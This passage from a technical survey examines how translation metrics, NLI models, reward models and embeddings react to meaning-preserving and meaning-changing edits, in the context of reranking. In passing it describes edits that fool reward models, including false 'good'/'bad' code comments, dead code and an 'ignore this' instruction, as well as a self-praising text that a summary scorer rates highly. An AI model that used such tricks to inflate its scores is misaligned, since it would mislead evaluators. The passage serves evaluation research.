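The judge found the same meaning in every pair from the families that change layout, surface conventions such as quotation marks, or padding around the text, and in 74% of pairs with word-level edits. The average over all edits meant to preserve meaning was 67%, compared with 15% for edits that deliberately add or change content. The judge can therefore tell the two groups apart, but it rejected about a third of the edits meant to preserve meaning. Tran attributes some of these rejections to the design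 of the edits, since putting an emotional appeal in front of a question does change the message.

The check used only six input texts, and its rates are averages, so they can't establish that any single edit preserved the meaning. The judge also makes mistakes in the other direction, such as accepting a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. The judge is itself a language model, though of a different kind from the scorer, which makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out. Tran doesn't claim the check guarantees that meaning is preserved.

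### The same edit on both texts of a ranked pair

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues deal with the quotation marks by adding them to both responses in a pair. Their example prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The better response is "Dolphin and shark." and the worse one lists sharks, whales and dolphins. If both gain the same quotation marks, both look equally odd, and the better one should still win. With $f$ as the reward model, $x$ as the prompt, $w$ as the better response, $l$ as the worse one, and a tilde for the edited versions, the requirement is

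$$\mathbb{1}[f(x,w) > f(x,l)] = \mathbb{1}[f(\tilde{x},\tilde{w}) > f(\tilde{x},\tilde{l})]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The edit no longer has to be harmless. It only has to harm both responses about equally.

That condition can fail too. Another edit deletes one random word from each response. If it deletes "shark" from "Dolphin and shark.", the better response no longer names two animals, while the longer response can lose a word without much harm. A reward model that then reverses their order may be right.

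The test can also miss errors that matter in reranking. Suppose a reward model takes two points off any response in quotation marks. When both responses have them, the order stays the same and the model passes. In a real pool, perhaps only one candidate has quotation marks, and losing two points may move it out of first place. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that some edits changed the scores a great deal but hardly affected the order, and they treat their ranking results as a lower bound on the effect of brittleness.

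### Measuring the size of an error

Raw score drops cannot be compared across scorers because each scorer has its own scale. Suppose an edit lowers scorer X from 0.85 to 0.80 and scorer Y from 70 to 60. Y's raw drop is 200 times as large, but Y's scores may also vary far more from one translation to the next. The normalised score drop divides by that variation:

$$\Delta = \frac{f(h,r) - f(h',r)}{\sigma_f}$$

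Here $h$ is the original translation, $h'$ is the edited one, and $r$ is the reference. $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the scorer's output over a fixed set of translations. If $\sigma_f$ is 0.05 for X and 20 for Y, the drops are 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations, so the edit affected X's score more strongly.

$\Delta$ depends on the set of translations used to compute $\sigma_f$. If they are all good, their scores lie close together, so $\sigma_f$ is small and the same edit produces a larger $\Delta$. A comparison between scorers is therefore fair only if they all use the same set. When comparing metrics with people, Huang and Baldwin computed each metric's spread from unedited translations, but each rater's spread from ratings that included edited ones. The edited sentences may have widened the human spread, which would make the human drops look smaller and overpenalisation look larger.

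Other ways of putting scores on a common scale also have problems. Michel and colleagues divide the drop by the original score, so a fall from 50 to 40 counts as 0.2. This works for chrF, which runs from 0 to 100, but not for a scorer whose zero point is arbitrary, because an average translation could score 0 and make the ratio undefined. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues map reward scores to the range 0 to 1 with the function $1/(1+e^{-f})$. A fall from 1 to −1 becomes 0.46, while an equal fall from 6 to 4 becomes 0.016. When a reward model is trained only on pairs, training determines only the differences between scores, not their level, so the size of the drop depends partly on an arbitrary constant.

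For reranking, the order of the candidates matters more than the size of the scores. The ranking accuracy drop uses $n$ pairs in which people have marked the better response:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[f(x_i,w_i) > f(x_i,l_i)] \qquad \text{drop} = A - \tilde{A}$$

$A$ is the accuracy before the edit and $\tilde{A}$ is the accuracy after it. If a reward model ranks nine of ten pairs correctly before the edit and seven afterwards, the drop is 20 percentage points.

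Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out. Suppose that in the same ten pairs, three correct rankings became wrong and the one wrong ranking became correct. The drop is still 20 points, but four choices changed. The rate of flipped choices counts all of them:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c_i \neq \tilde{c}_i]$$

Here $c_i$ is the candidate that the scorer ranks first before the edit, and $\tilde{c}_i$ is the one it ranks first afterwards. An edited candidate counts as the same candidate. In the example, $F$ is 40%. The formula also works for pools of more than two candidates and needs no human labels.

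Tran reports a real case with language models that answer multiple-choice science questions. Swapping in easily confused words, such as "off" for "of", changed about fifty of each model's answers but left its accuracy almost unchanged. A flip between two equally good candidates does no harm, so testers need both $F$, which shows how unstable the choices are, and the accuracy drop, which shows whether they got worse.

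### Why a test needs four kinds of pair

Even good measures can mislead if the test pairs are badly chosen. A scorer that only counts shared words can look excellent or terrible, depending on how wording and meaning are correlated in the test set. To separate the two, a test needs all four combinations of similar or different wording with the same or different meaning. The table starts from the sentence about Green, "Green left the band in 1970," and gives each sentence's word overlap with it. Word overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two sentences together.

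| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High overlap | "Green quit the band in 1970." (0.71) | "Green left the band in 1980." (0.71) |
| Low overlap | "Green's time with the group ended in 1970." (0.27) | "Green's time with the group began in 1970." (0.27) |

Within each row the overlap is the same, so a scorer that measures only overlap gives both sentences the same score. It would do no better than chance, which is the correct result. But the same scorer would get everything right on a test that contained only the top left and bottom right sentences, and everything wrong on one that contained only the top right and bottom left.

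In a large set of question pairs from Quora, pairs that share the same words usually have the same meaning. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) found in *PAWS* that a BERT model trained on this set was over 90% accurate on other Quora pairs. It was only 33% accurate on new pairs that shared nearly all their words but often differed in meaning, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Adding about 12,000 of the new pairs to the training data raised accuracy on this kind of pair to 85%.

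PAWS contains 108,463 sentence pairs. To make them, Zhang, Baldridge and He swapped words of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names, and used a language model to discard unnatural results. Swapping usually changed the meaning, so they also translated sentences into German and back, which usually preserved it. Five people judged whether the sentences in each pair had the same meaning, and individual judgements matched the majority 92% to 95% of the time. The main dataset keeps only pairs on which at least four of the five agreed. This makes the labels reliable, but it also removes the borderline cases, where it would be hardest to tell whether a score is wrong.

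Frias (2026) shows the opposite imbalance in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, a preprint auditing software that treats two texts as equivalent when the cosine of their vectors exceeds a threshold. People tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but to restate it in new words throughout. In Frias's material, natural reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful restatements about 0.06. A tester who simply writes examples of each will therefore tend to fill only the top right and bottom left of the table.

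Frias measured how much this matters with the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning scores higher than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, so 0.5 is chance. He ran nine embedding set-ups on two tasks. When the test included only reversals in similar words and restatements in different words, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 results, meaning that every reversal scored higher than every restatement. When the test included all four kinds of pair and compared only pairs with similar overlap, the same set-ups scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The first test therefore made the encoders look worse than chance, although some of them could detect differences in meaning fairly well.

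PAWS includes both paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so it fills both high-overlap cells, although Frias counts it as filling only one of the four cells. It has no low-overlap pairs. Frias's own set covers all four cells, but it has only ten pairs per cell for each task, labeled by one person, so it is more useful as a model for building tests than for measuring any encoder precisely.

Cells meant to have equal overlap can still end up unbalanced. In Frias's first hand-written set, two such groups had average overlaps of 0.72 and 0.52. For the final set, Frias matched the overlap separately for each starting sentence, and did so before running any encoder so that the scores could not influence the choice of pairs.

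## How strongly do scorers react to edits that leave the meaning intact?

In 2023, Huang and Baldwin searched for small edits that lower a translation's score and gathered 102,176 of them, including the change from "pot" to "casserole". The BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET models they tested are now outdated, dating from 2021 or earlier, but the study is still useful because people rated how much meaning was lost in a sample of the edits.

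### Edits found by search

Huang and Baldwin took about 19,000 English translations of German sentences, made by systems that competed in 2012, 2017 and 2022. They used four search programs to edit the translations and look for versions that scored more than one standard deviation lower. To keep the edited text fluent, they allowed its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, to rise by no more than 10.

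The table gives the share of translations for which each program succeeded. A range covers the three competition years.

| Search program and its edits | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE: a language model replaces, inserts or merges words | 99% | 99–100% | 20–21% |
| Genetic algorithm: swaps words for others with similar vectors | 71–76% | 75–80% | 12% |
| Input Reduction: deletes words | 38–44% | 31–34% | 50–53% |
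| DeepWordBug: changes characters | 7–11% | 7–12% | 10–18% |

The search allowed edits that change the meaning, so the high shares for BERTScore and BLEURT are not error rates. A sentence that has lost a word may deserve a lower score. COMET was most vulnerable to deletions, which are likely to remove meaning.

To separate errors from deserved penalties, Huang and Baldwin collected human ratings for 2,800 pairs of original and edited translations, about 78 for each of the 36 combinations of metric, year and search program. In 25 of these combinations, the metric's scores fell significantly more than the human ratings did.

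The raters thought many of these edits made the translation worse, so the study measures overpenalisation rather than reactions to edits that change nothing. In the casserole example, the raters still scored the edited translation above average, at 0.27, but COMET scored it below average.

The comparison is also biased towards finding overpenalisation, because it includes only edits that had lowered a metric's score by more than one standard deviation, with no matching condition on the human ratings. If a metric is right on average but noisy, it will exaggerate some losses and understate others. A search for large drops will mostly collect the exaggerated ones, making the metric look too harsh overall. The 25 combinations show that overpenalised edits are easy to find, but not how common they are.

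Huang and Baldwin's self-consistency test of BERTScore gave much lower figures. Among 4,000 translations, CLARE found a contradiction for 2.6% to 5.8%, depending on the year, and the other two word-level programs found one for 0.2% to 1.6%. The character-level program found none. These programs search deliberately for contradictions, so an ordinary edit should cause one even less often.

### One punctuation mark

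Adding a full stop is a much simpler edit, and it can be found without a search program. Jwalapuram (2023), in *Pulling Out All The Full Stops*, took sentences that had no closing punctuation, such as headlines, and used each one as its own reference. The metrics first scored an exact copy and then a copy with one extra character at the end, which was either a punctuation mark or, for comparison, a random character.

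The table shows how far the average score fell, with COMET, BLEURT and BERTScore multiplied by 100. The metrics use different scales, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Metric and language | Full stop | Question mark | Random character |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, German | 7.5 | 24.9 | 32.2 |
| COMET, Ukrainian | 0.8 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| BLEURT, German | 4.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
| BERTScore, German | 5.2 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
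| chrF, German | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A question mark can turn a statement into a question, so it may deserve a larger penalty, which makes the full stop a cleaner test. In German, a full stop lowered the COMET score about a quarter as much as a random character that damaged the last word. Human raters might also take off a little for a full stop at the end of a headline, but Jwalapuram collected no human ratings to measure this.

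In German, Japanese and Ukrainian, adding a full stop lowered BERTScore more than adding a random character did. This result is harder to defend, because a person would hardly prefer a damaged word to an added full stop. The matching formula may explain it. The full stop is an extra token with no counterpart in the reference, whereas a stray letter attached to the last word leaves something similar to match.

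COMET normally takes a source in another language, but here it received the same sentence as source and reference. Jwalapuram also found similar cases in real translations. Adding a full stop to "Deauthorize your e-book reader" lowered its COMET score by 1.9 points. In another translation, changing "Elon Musk lets Tesla shares rise" to "Elon Musk makes Tesla shares rise", which alters the meaning, lowered the score by only 0.8.

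Mismatched punctuation is common enough to matter. In the 2022 competition data, the source and the reference ended with different punctuation in up to 5% of Ukrainian-to-English sentences and up to 10% of Japanese-to-English ones. A system that copies the source's punctuation can unfairly lose points on these sentences.

### Paraphrases that change an NLI label

An NLI model outputs a label, so an overreaction shows up as a changed label, and we don't need a threshold for how large a score drop is too large. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tested six models from the BART, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. In its example, "There were beads of perspiration on his brow" entails "Sweat built up upon his face", so it should also entail "The sweat had built up on his face".

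The researchers kept only sentence pairs that the NLI model had classified correctly, and had a language model rephrase the second sentence of each pair. They accepted a rephrasing only if the same NLI model found that it and the original sentence entailed each other. After collecting five accepted rephrasings for a pair, they substituted each one for the original sentence and ran the NLI model again.

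On text similar to the models' training data, at least one of the five rephrased versions changed the label for 12.9% of pairs. On other datasets, the average was 23.7%. The model had already classified each rephrasing as equivalent, so every changed label contradicts its other outputs.

Because a model can approve a bad rephrasing, two people checked 100 rephrasings and accepted 99%. If 1% of rephrasings are bad and each pair has five, bad rephrasings could explain changed labels in at most about 5% of pairs. Most of the 12.9% of pairs with changed labels would remain unexplained, though the 1% estimate comes from a small sample.

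The 12.9% figure counts a pair if any of its five rephrasings changes the label. The rate for a single rephrasing is lower, between 2.6% and 12.9%. It would be 2.6%, a fifth of the figure, if only one rephrasing changed the label in each affected pair, and 12.9% if all five did.

Arakelyan and colleagues also say that more than half of the changes were to the opposite label, but they count every change to a pair first labelled neutral, which has no opposite. Among pairs labelled as entailment, 13.4% changed label, including 2.8% that changed to contradiction. Most of the errors were therefore smaller than the claim suggests, but they can still make a two-way entailment test reject a true paraphrase.

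Larger models were only slightly less sensitive to these edits. The share of affected pairs fell from 13.8% for the smallest DeBERTa model to 11.5% for the largest. For DistilBART, a compressed version of BART, the share was 16.8%, compared with 12.4% for BART itself.

### Reward models

reWordBench tests reward models on a much wider range of changes, using 28 edits. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues tested ten models that were among the leaders in December 2024 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. Seven give each response a score, and three are language models that read both responses and name the better one. Random guessing would pick the better response 50% of the time.

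The edits fall into three groups: fixed templates, imitations of natural noise, and edits for particular subjects such as code and mathematics. The table gives examples from each group, with the drop in accuracy in percentage points. The averages weight the ten models equally, and a negative drop means accuracy rose.

| Group | Edit | Average drop | Range over ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and both responses | 0 | −4 to 2 |
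| Template | The better response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 17 | 3 to 43 |
| Natural noise | One word deleted from the prompt and from each response | 2 | −1 to 4 |
| Natural noise | Typos from neighbouring keys in 30% of words | 5 | −6 to 17 |
| Mathematics | Answer formats exchanged | 10 | −1 to 23 |
| Code | The other response's code added where it never runs | 48 | 17 to 78 |
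| Code | Comments that call the correct code "bad" and the wrong code "good" | 59 | 35 to 86 |

The two edits with the largest effects are designed to work against the better response, whereas the quotation marks and typos affect both responses alike. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues put the comment "bad" on both programs, the average drop was only about 2 points. The false comments still reveal a serious weakness. They don't change what either program does, yet they led one model to choose the correct program only 10% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

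An instruction to ignore a quoted answer is a less clear test, because the better response then repeats text that the prompt said to ignore. A reward model might treat that as a failure to follow instructions. The response still answers the question, but the edit has made the task more confusing.

A milder edit swapped the answer formats of the correct and wrong solutions. One Skywork model's accuracy fell from 95% to 73% when the box was moved from the correct solution's answer to the wrong one's. In general, the reward for the correct solution went down and the reward for the wrong one went up, which suggests that the models had learned to associate the box with correct answers.

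#### Paraphrases and lookalike letters

Paraphrasing affected most models more than typos did, lowering the accuracy of at least seven of the ten by 8 to 16 points. Some of those changes may be justified, since the same language model rewrote both responses and could have removed real differences in clarity or style. Translating the texts into Spanish and back lowered the accuracy of the same seven models by 5 to 15 points.

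Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "e" for a Latin one, leaves the text looking the same to a reader but gives the tokenizer different characters. For at least eight of the models, this lowered accuracy by 20 to 39 points, to between 51% and 63%, not far above guessing. Such letters are rare in text from a language model but can occur in text extracted from scanned pages.

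Some meaningless additions improved accuracy. When Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues added phrases such as "and true is true" to the end of each text, the share of cases in which QRM-Llama3.1-8B chose the better response rose from 71% to 83%. This improvement is also a sign of brittleness, because the phrases give no information about which response is better.

Because different edits affected different models, the leaderboard order also changed. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original texts lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. A developer who picks a reward model by its RewardBench result may therefore get one that is less accurate than its competitors on text that looks slightly different.

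Larger models were not necessarily more robust either. The 27-billion-parameter Skywork model lost 17 points of accuracy when typos from neighbouring keys were added, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same series lost 4. The larger model was also less accurate on these texts before the typos, at 83% against 91%.

### Embeddings and noisy documents

Sentence-embedding models are often used on whole documents. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) tested five of them on research papers, bills and news articles. They made three noisy copies of each document: one with capitals in random places, one missing every tenth character, and one with digits in place of some letters, such as "3" for "e". They also made copies with a changed meaning, for instance by shuffling the words. A good scorer should rate the noisy copies as most similar to the original, a summary as less similar,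 and the copies with a changed meaning as least similar.

On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small scored 0.011 for robustness to noise, and Google's gemini-embedding-001, the best of the five models, scored 0.319. The Levenshtein ratio, a simple comparison of characters, scored higher, at 0.333. Despite its low robustness, text-embedding-3-small was the best of all at grouping documents by topic.

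These scores are weaker evidence of overreaction than they seem, because a scorer can fail either by rating a noisy copy too low or by rating a changed copy too high, and the total doesn't separate the two errors. *SAGE* also describes the score in two ways. The main text counts documents on which the whole order is right, while the appendix averages the success rates of three separate comparisons.

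If the appendix is right, the result for text-embedding-3-small does point to overreaction. An average of 0.011 over three comparisons means that none of them can have succeeded more than 3.3% of the time. One of the three succeeds only if every noisy copy is closer to the original than the summary is. For nearly every document, the model would have rated at least one noisy copy as less similar to the original than a summary a fraction of the original's length. However, removing a tenth of a document's characters is far more than a small edit.

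### Tests in which scorers stayed steady

Huang and Baldwin found that changing characters rarely lowered a score by a full standard deviation, and concluded that all three metrics seemed insensitive to such changes. Their fluency rule, a limit on perplexity, may explain some or all of this result. A typo usually makes a text much less probable under a language model, so the limit probably excluded many misspelled versions before their scores could count.

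The reward models provide better evidence, because Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues set no such limit. With typos in 30% of the words, seven of the ten models lost no more than 6 points of accuracy. Extra spaces around punctuation lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2 points. Both responses had the same kind of noise, though, so a typo in only one candidate might do more harm.

The most direct evidence against brittleness comes from *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025), which covers Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Gujarati. The language model GPT-4.1 paraphrased up to 150 human-written news summaries in each language. Only paraphrases that two native speakers both approved for meaning, grammar, clarity and detail stayed in the test. Paraphrasing and replacing words with synonyms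 both had minimal impact on COMET's scores.

This careful check of meaning contradicts the idea that COMET reacts strongly to any change of wording. Three features of the experiment limit how far the result applies to reranking.

- The paraphrased texts were summaries, while COMET learned from rated translations.
- They were also the human-written texts that serve as references. A machine-made summary usually differs from its reference in wording already, so a second wording of the reference may be no further away. In Huang and Baldwin's test, the edit changed a translation that was often close to its reference.
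- Kulkarni and colleagues report average drops for each language. An average can stay almost the same while a few texts gain or lose a lot, and in reranking a few large errors can be enough to change the winner.

COMET's scores may also be stable partly because the metric is insensitive to changes in meaning. In four of the six languages, they stayed stable even when Kulkarni and colleagues negated a verb.

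### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose their edits. A random edit shows how a scorer usually behaves, while a search looks for the worst case. Let $p$ be the share of possible edits that cause a large drop. One random edit causes such a drop with probability $p$, but if a program tries $k$ edits independently, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

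With $p$ at 1% and 200 attempts, the program succeeds 87% of the time. CLARE does better because it uses the score after each change to choose the next one. So a 99% success rate for BERTScore is consistent with a small average reaction to paraphrases. Candidates in a reranking pool are sampled, without a search for the wording that the scorer handles worst. Random edits are therefore a better guide to how often errors occur there, while searched edits better show how large those errors can be.

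BLEURT and COMET did worst on the high-quality translations from 2022. Adding the sentences edited by CLARE or the genetic algorithm to that set lowered the correlation with human ratings by more than 0.2 for BLEURT and more than 0.4 for COMET. This is a problem for reranking, which often means choosing between several good translations with small differences in wording.

The NLI results show a similar rise on unfamiliar text, partly because the models classify that text poorly. For ANLI, a dataset of especially hard sentence pairs, at least one rephrasing changed the label in 41% to 49% of cases. The models had classified only 27% to 53% of the original ANLI pairs correctly, and guessing among three labels would give 33%. Many of their correct answers must have been lucky, and such answers change easily when the wording does. The 12.9% on familiar text is a better measure of sensitivity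 to wording.

Scorers seem less reliable on short texts. Huang and Baldwin found that the translations on which metrics and people disagreed most were slightly shorter than the rest. Jwalapuram found that scorers penalised punctuation changes about as heavily as severe errors, mainly in short sentences. Both findings are consistent with how averaging token vectors dilutes an edit in a longer text.

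It is harder to say how much newer scorers have improved, because none of these tests covers MetricX-25 or a judge as recent as Gemini 3.5 Flash. The closest comparison is with the three language models in reWordBench that pick the better of two responses. The strongest of them on the original texts, a 70-billion-parameter Skywork model, lost 2 points to typos from neighbouring keys, 10 to paraphrases, 15 to swapped answer formats and 32 to lookalike letters. So even a large judge could tolerate one harmless kind of edit and fail on another, at least in late 2024.

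## Which real changes of meaning do the same scorers miss?

A scorer that misses a wrong year can do as much harm as one that overreacts to a comma. Suppose two candidates differ in the year and in a small point of style. If the year doesn't affect the score, the ranking depends only on style, and the system may output the sentence with the wrong year because it reads slightly better.

An obvious way to reduce overpenalisation is to train a scorer to give paraphrases the same score, as Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues did with reward models. But this training may also teach the scorer to ignore small changes in wording that alter the meaning.

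Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found this side effect in NLI models. They trained a RoBERTa model on sentences with words randomly replaced by near-synonyms, then tested it with two kinds of attack. The first used synonyms to make the model abandon a correct label, and the training cut its success rate from 31% to 10%. The second replaced one word with its opposite, such as "employers" with "employee", and succeeded if the model kept its old label. The training raised that attack's success rate from 56% to 67%.

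The near-synonyms may partly explain the trade-off. Software chose them because their word vectors were close, and one of the resulting sentences contains the phrase "have incessant to operate motor vehicles". Training a model to ignore such changes teaches it to ignore damage to the sentence. The trade-off also depends on the training method. Another method cut the synonym attack's success rate to 20% but left the antonym attack's at 57%. Training on both kinds of edit brought the rates to 28% and 33%. These rates are approximate because an antonym doesn't always change the correct label.

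### Tests from 2022

Two studies from 2022 looked for missed errors on a large scale. The scorers they tested are now old.

*DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) tested whether 14 metrics give a translation a lower score when an error is added to it. Its 31,000 examples were built from sentences in ten languages and their English translations. Each example has one error in the translation, made with one of 35 kinds of edit and graded by severity. A repeated word is minor, while a wrong number, an added "not" or a replaced name is critical.

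Learned metrics lowered their scores for translations with errors far more reliably than metrics that count shared words or characters. But the size of the drop often had little to do with the severity of the error. COMET-QE, a version of COMET that works without a reference translation, lowered its score more for a misspelled or repeated word than for a replaced name, such as John Oliver for Stephen Colbert, or even a completely unrelated translation.

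He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, damaged human-written texts by increasing amounts and checked whether the average score kept falling. The metrics passed most of the tests. In one failure, cutting off the end of a news summary didn't lower BERTScore's $F_1$. The missing content lowered recall, but precision rose enough to offset it. The researchers suggest that different summaries of an article agree more in their openings than in their endings, so the cut removed the words that matched worst.

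They also tested UniEval, which asks a language model whether a summary is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. A text consisting only of the claim that it was a coherent, consistent and relevant summary scored 0.905, higher than the 0.864 average for the human-written summaries.

### REBEAL: damaging the reference

Most tests damage the translation, but in REBEAL, Kim and colleagues damaged the reference in seven ways, including the name swaps described earlier. They started from 705 passages translated from English into each of German, Chinese and Korean, with human-corrected references. They used the language model GPT-5.5 to reverse the negations and supply the wrong names, and simple rules to make the other changes. Native speakers who compared a sample of clean and damaged references preferred the clean ones 99.8% of the time.

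The main measure is the violation rate, the share of passages in which the damaged reference gives the translation a higher score:

$$\nu = \frac{\text{number of passages with } M(h,\tilde{r}) > M(h,r)}{\text{number of all passages}}$$

Here $M$ is the metric, $h$ the translation, $r$ the clean reference and $\tilde{r}$ the damaged one. Kim and colleagues tested eight metrics, but three are QE models that do not use the reference, so only five have a violation rate. The table gives averages over the three languages.

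| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters reversed or deleted | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Pieces of the English source left in | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Replaced by a translation into a third language | 0% | 0% | 4% | 12% | 14% |
| Replaced by a neighbouring passage | 0% | 4% | 6% | 4% | 4% |
| Neighbouring passage added at the end | 0% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
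| Negation added or removed | 6% | 5% | 2% | 7% | 4% |
| Names replaced by other names | 98% | 95% | 65% | 27% | 23% |

#### Typos and negation

Kim and colleagues say that a robust metric should ignore typographical noise, but the near-zero violation rates for typos don't show that the metrics do this. The violation rate counts any drop in score as correct, so a metric that lost half its score over a few typos would still have a rate of zero.

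The average drops, each on the metric's own scale, are more informative. The first row uses the lightest level of typos, which affects about 30% of the reference.

| Damage to the reference | chrF | BERTScore | UniTE | XCOMET-XXL | MetricX-24-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, lightest level | 13.0 | 0.068 | 0.555 | 0.214 | 6.19 |
| Negation added or removed | 5.3 | 0.011 | 0.395 | 0.073 | 1.16 |

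Every metric's score fell more from the typos than from the reversed statement, about six times as much for BERTScore and about five times as much for MetricX-24. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the typos affect many words and the negation only one or two. Still, a reader would understand most lightly misspelled references, but would be misled by a negation that changes "the drug worked" to "the drug did not work".

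#### Names

The 95% and 98% figures for swapped names may be unreliable. If a translation contains the right name, putting a wrong one in the reference should lower chrF, because the two texts then share fewer characters. Instead, chrF rose by an average of 43 points out of 100, far more than a changed name could explain.

The rise was also larger in references with few names to replace (49 points) than in those with many (33 points). This suggests that the swaps themselves lowered chrF and that something else in the damaged references raised it. The German example that Kim and colleagues print is consistent with this, because its original reference contains no name and the damaged version rewords the whole sentence. If other references were reworded too, some may have been closer to the translation than the clean reference was.

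The same doubt applies to the violation rates of 23% for MetricX-24 and 27% for XCOMET, because both metrics scored the same references. Both did worst on the references with the fewest names, at 30% and 38%. That would be the most worrying case, since 87% of the real references with a marked name error contain exactly one. But a clean test would have to change only the name.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether damaged references would mislead a translation model, Qwen3.5-27B, when it was given the source as well. Swapping names in the reference changed the output far less than any other damage did. They conclude that the model discounts a name that contradicts the source, so a metric could learn to do the same. But they measured change by counting edited words. In a passage of about 50 words, copying one wrong name adds only about two edits per 100 words, so a small change doesn't prove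 that the model rejected the name.

#### Other languages and real errors

XCOMET and MetricX-24 barely lowered their scores when the reference was in the wrong language. MetricX-24's average drop was 0.78, compared with 7.11 for an unrelated passage in the right language. These small drops don't show that the scorers missed a change of meaning, because a Spanish sentence can mean the same as a German one. REBEAL treats the small drops as a fault, and they may be one when the task is to judge a finished translation.

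In the WMT competitions from 2022 to 2024, raters marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of reference passages, depending on the language pair. To test how real reference errors affect metrics, Kim and colleagues scored 288 German translations without marked errors against a second human translation. XCOMET averaged 0.961 where the second translation was clean and 0.910 where it had errors. But the average score from CometKiwi, a QE model that doesn't use the second translation, fell slightly more, so those passages may simply be harder to score.

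Combining the two types of score helped little. Averaging a metric with its QE counterpart can't change the violation rate, because the QE score is the same for both references. Taking the lower of the two scores cut XCOMET's violation rate from 38% to 21% on the references with the fewest names, but the combined score then came from the QE model in 55% to 80% of passages.

### Why wrong references matter for MBR

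MBR depends on the same ability that REBEAL tests, although REBEAL doesn't test MBR itself. MBR's pseudo-references are samples from the model, and some contain wrong names, wrong years or missing negations.

Suppose candidate A has the right year and candidate B the wrong one, and they are otherwise identical. A share $q$ of the pseudo-references has B's wrong year, and the rest have the right one. Let $d$ be the amount by which the similarity score falls when the years differ. A loses $qd$ on average and B loses $(1-q)d$, so A's lead is

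$$(1-q)d - qd = (1-2q)\,d$$

With 30% of the pseudo-references wrong and a drop of 0.6, as in the earlier example about Green, A leads by 0.24. If the drop is only 0.01, the lead shrinks to 0.004, and a slightly smoother phrase in B can outweigh it. A correct majority among the samples then helps little, which is consistent with COMET's choice of "1980". If a mismatch raises the score, $d$ is negative and the correct majority lowers A's score relative to B's.

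QE reranking avoids this problem because it uses no pseudo-references, but it can still miss errors. For *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection*, Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,850 Greek translations with one deliberate error each, which two translation experts reviewed. The study compared each with a correct translation of the same English sentence. CometKiwi-22, the QE model in some of the 2026 reranking experiments described earlier, scored the correct version higher in 94.5% of pairs. The best of five embedding models did so in 89.3%.

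CometKiwi did much better than the embeddings on tense, pronouns and who did what to whom. But it was much weaker on dates and times, and also weaker on numbers. A wrong date is easy to overlook in a fluent sentence, so a reranker that relies on CometKiwi alone is weak where a reader may need it most. QE scores can also miss errors that build up over several sentences. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) reports that translation models with good COMET-QE scores still often switched between masculine and feminine forms for the same person, which made one person seem like several.

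### Negation in sentence embeddings

Embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and opposites occur in much the same contexts. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) report that MPNet, a widely used encoder, gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", but only 0.78 with "There is no doubt that global warming is real". A reranker using these scores would rank the contradiction above the paraphrase.

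Scorers can miss a negation even more easily in a long sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a funding notice of more than 40 words, which says that money "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98.

Truong and colleagues showed that training can make a scorer better at detecting negation. They generated negated and hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences and trained MPNet to place the hedged versions closer to the original than the negated ones. Its average score on four negation tests rose from 32 to 54, but its score fell from 80.3 to 77.5 on general tests of sentence similarity and from 43.1 to 35.8 on document search.

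### When "must" becomes "may"

In *LexFlip*, Baral (2026) made 373 small edits that change the meaning of French sentences from two Quebec laws, on car insurance and road safety. Some turn *doit* ("must") into *peut* ("may") or the reverse. Others remove a negation, multiply an amount by ten, or swap the insurer and the insured. The original and edited sentences have an average word overlap of 0.93, so all the pairs belong in the four-cell table's cell for similar wording and different meaning.

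Baral objects to two checks that developers of legal metrics often use. One requires a sentence paired with itself to get the highest score, and the other requires a pair of unrelated sentences to get the lowest. A scorer that only counts shared words passes both. LexFlip therefore measures how much of the range between these two extremes the scorer uses for the legal change. With $m$ as the scorer, $s$ as the original sentence, $s'$ as the edited one and $u$ as an unrelated one,

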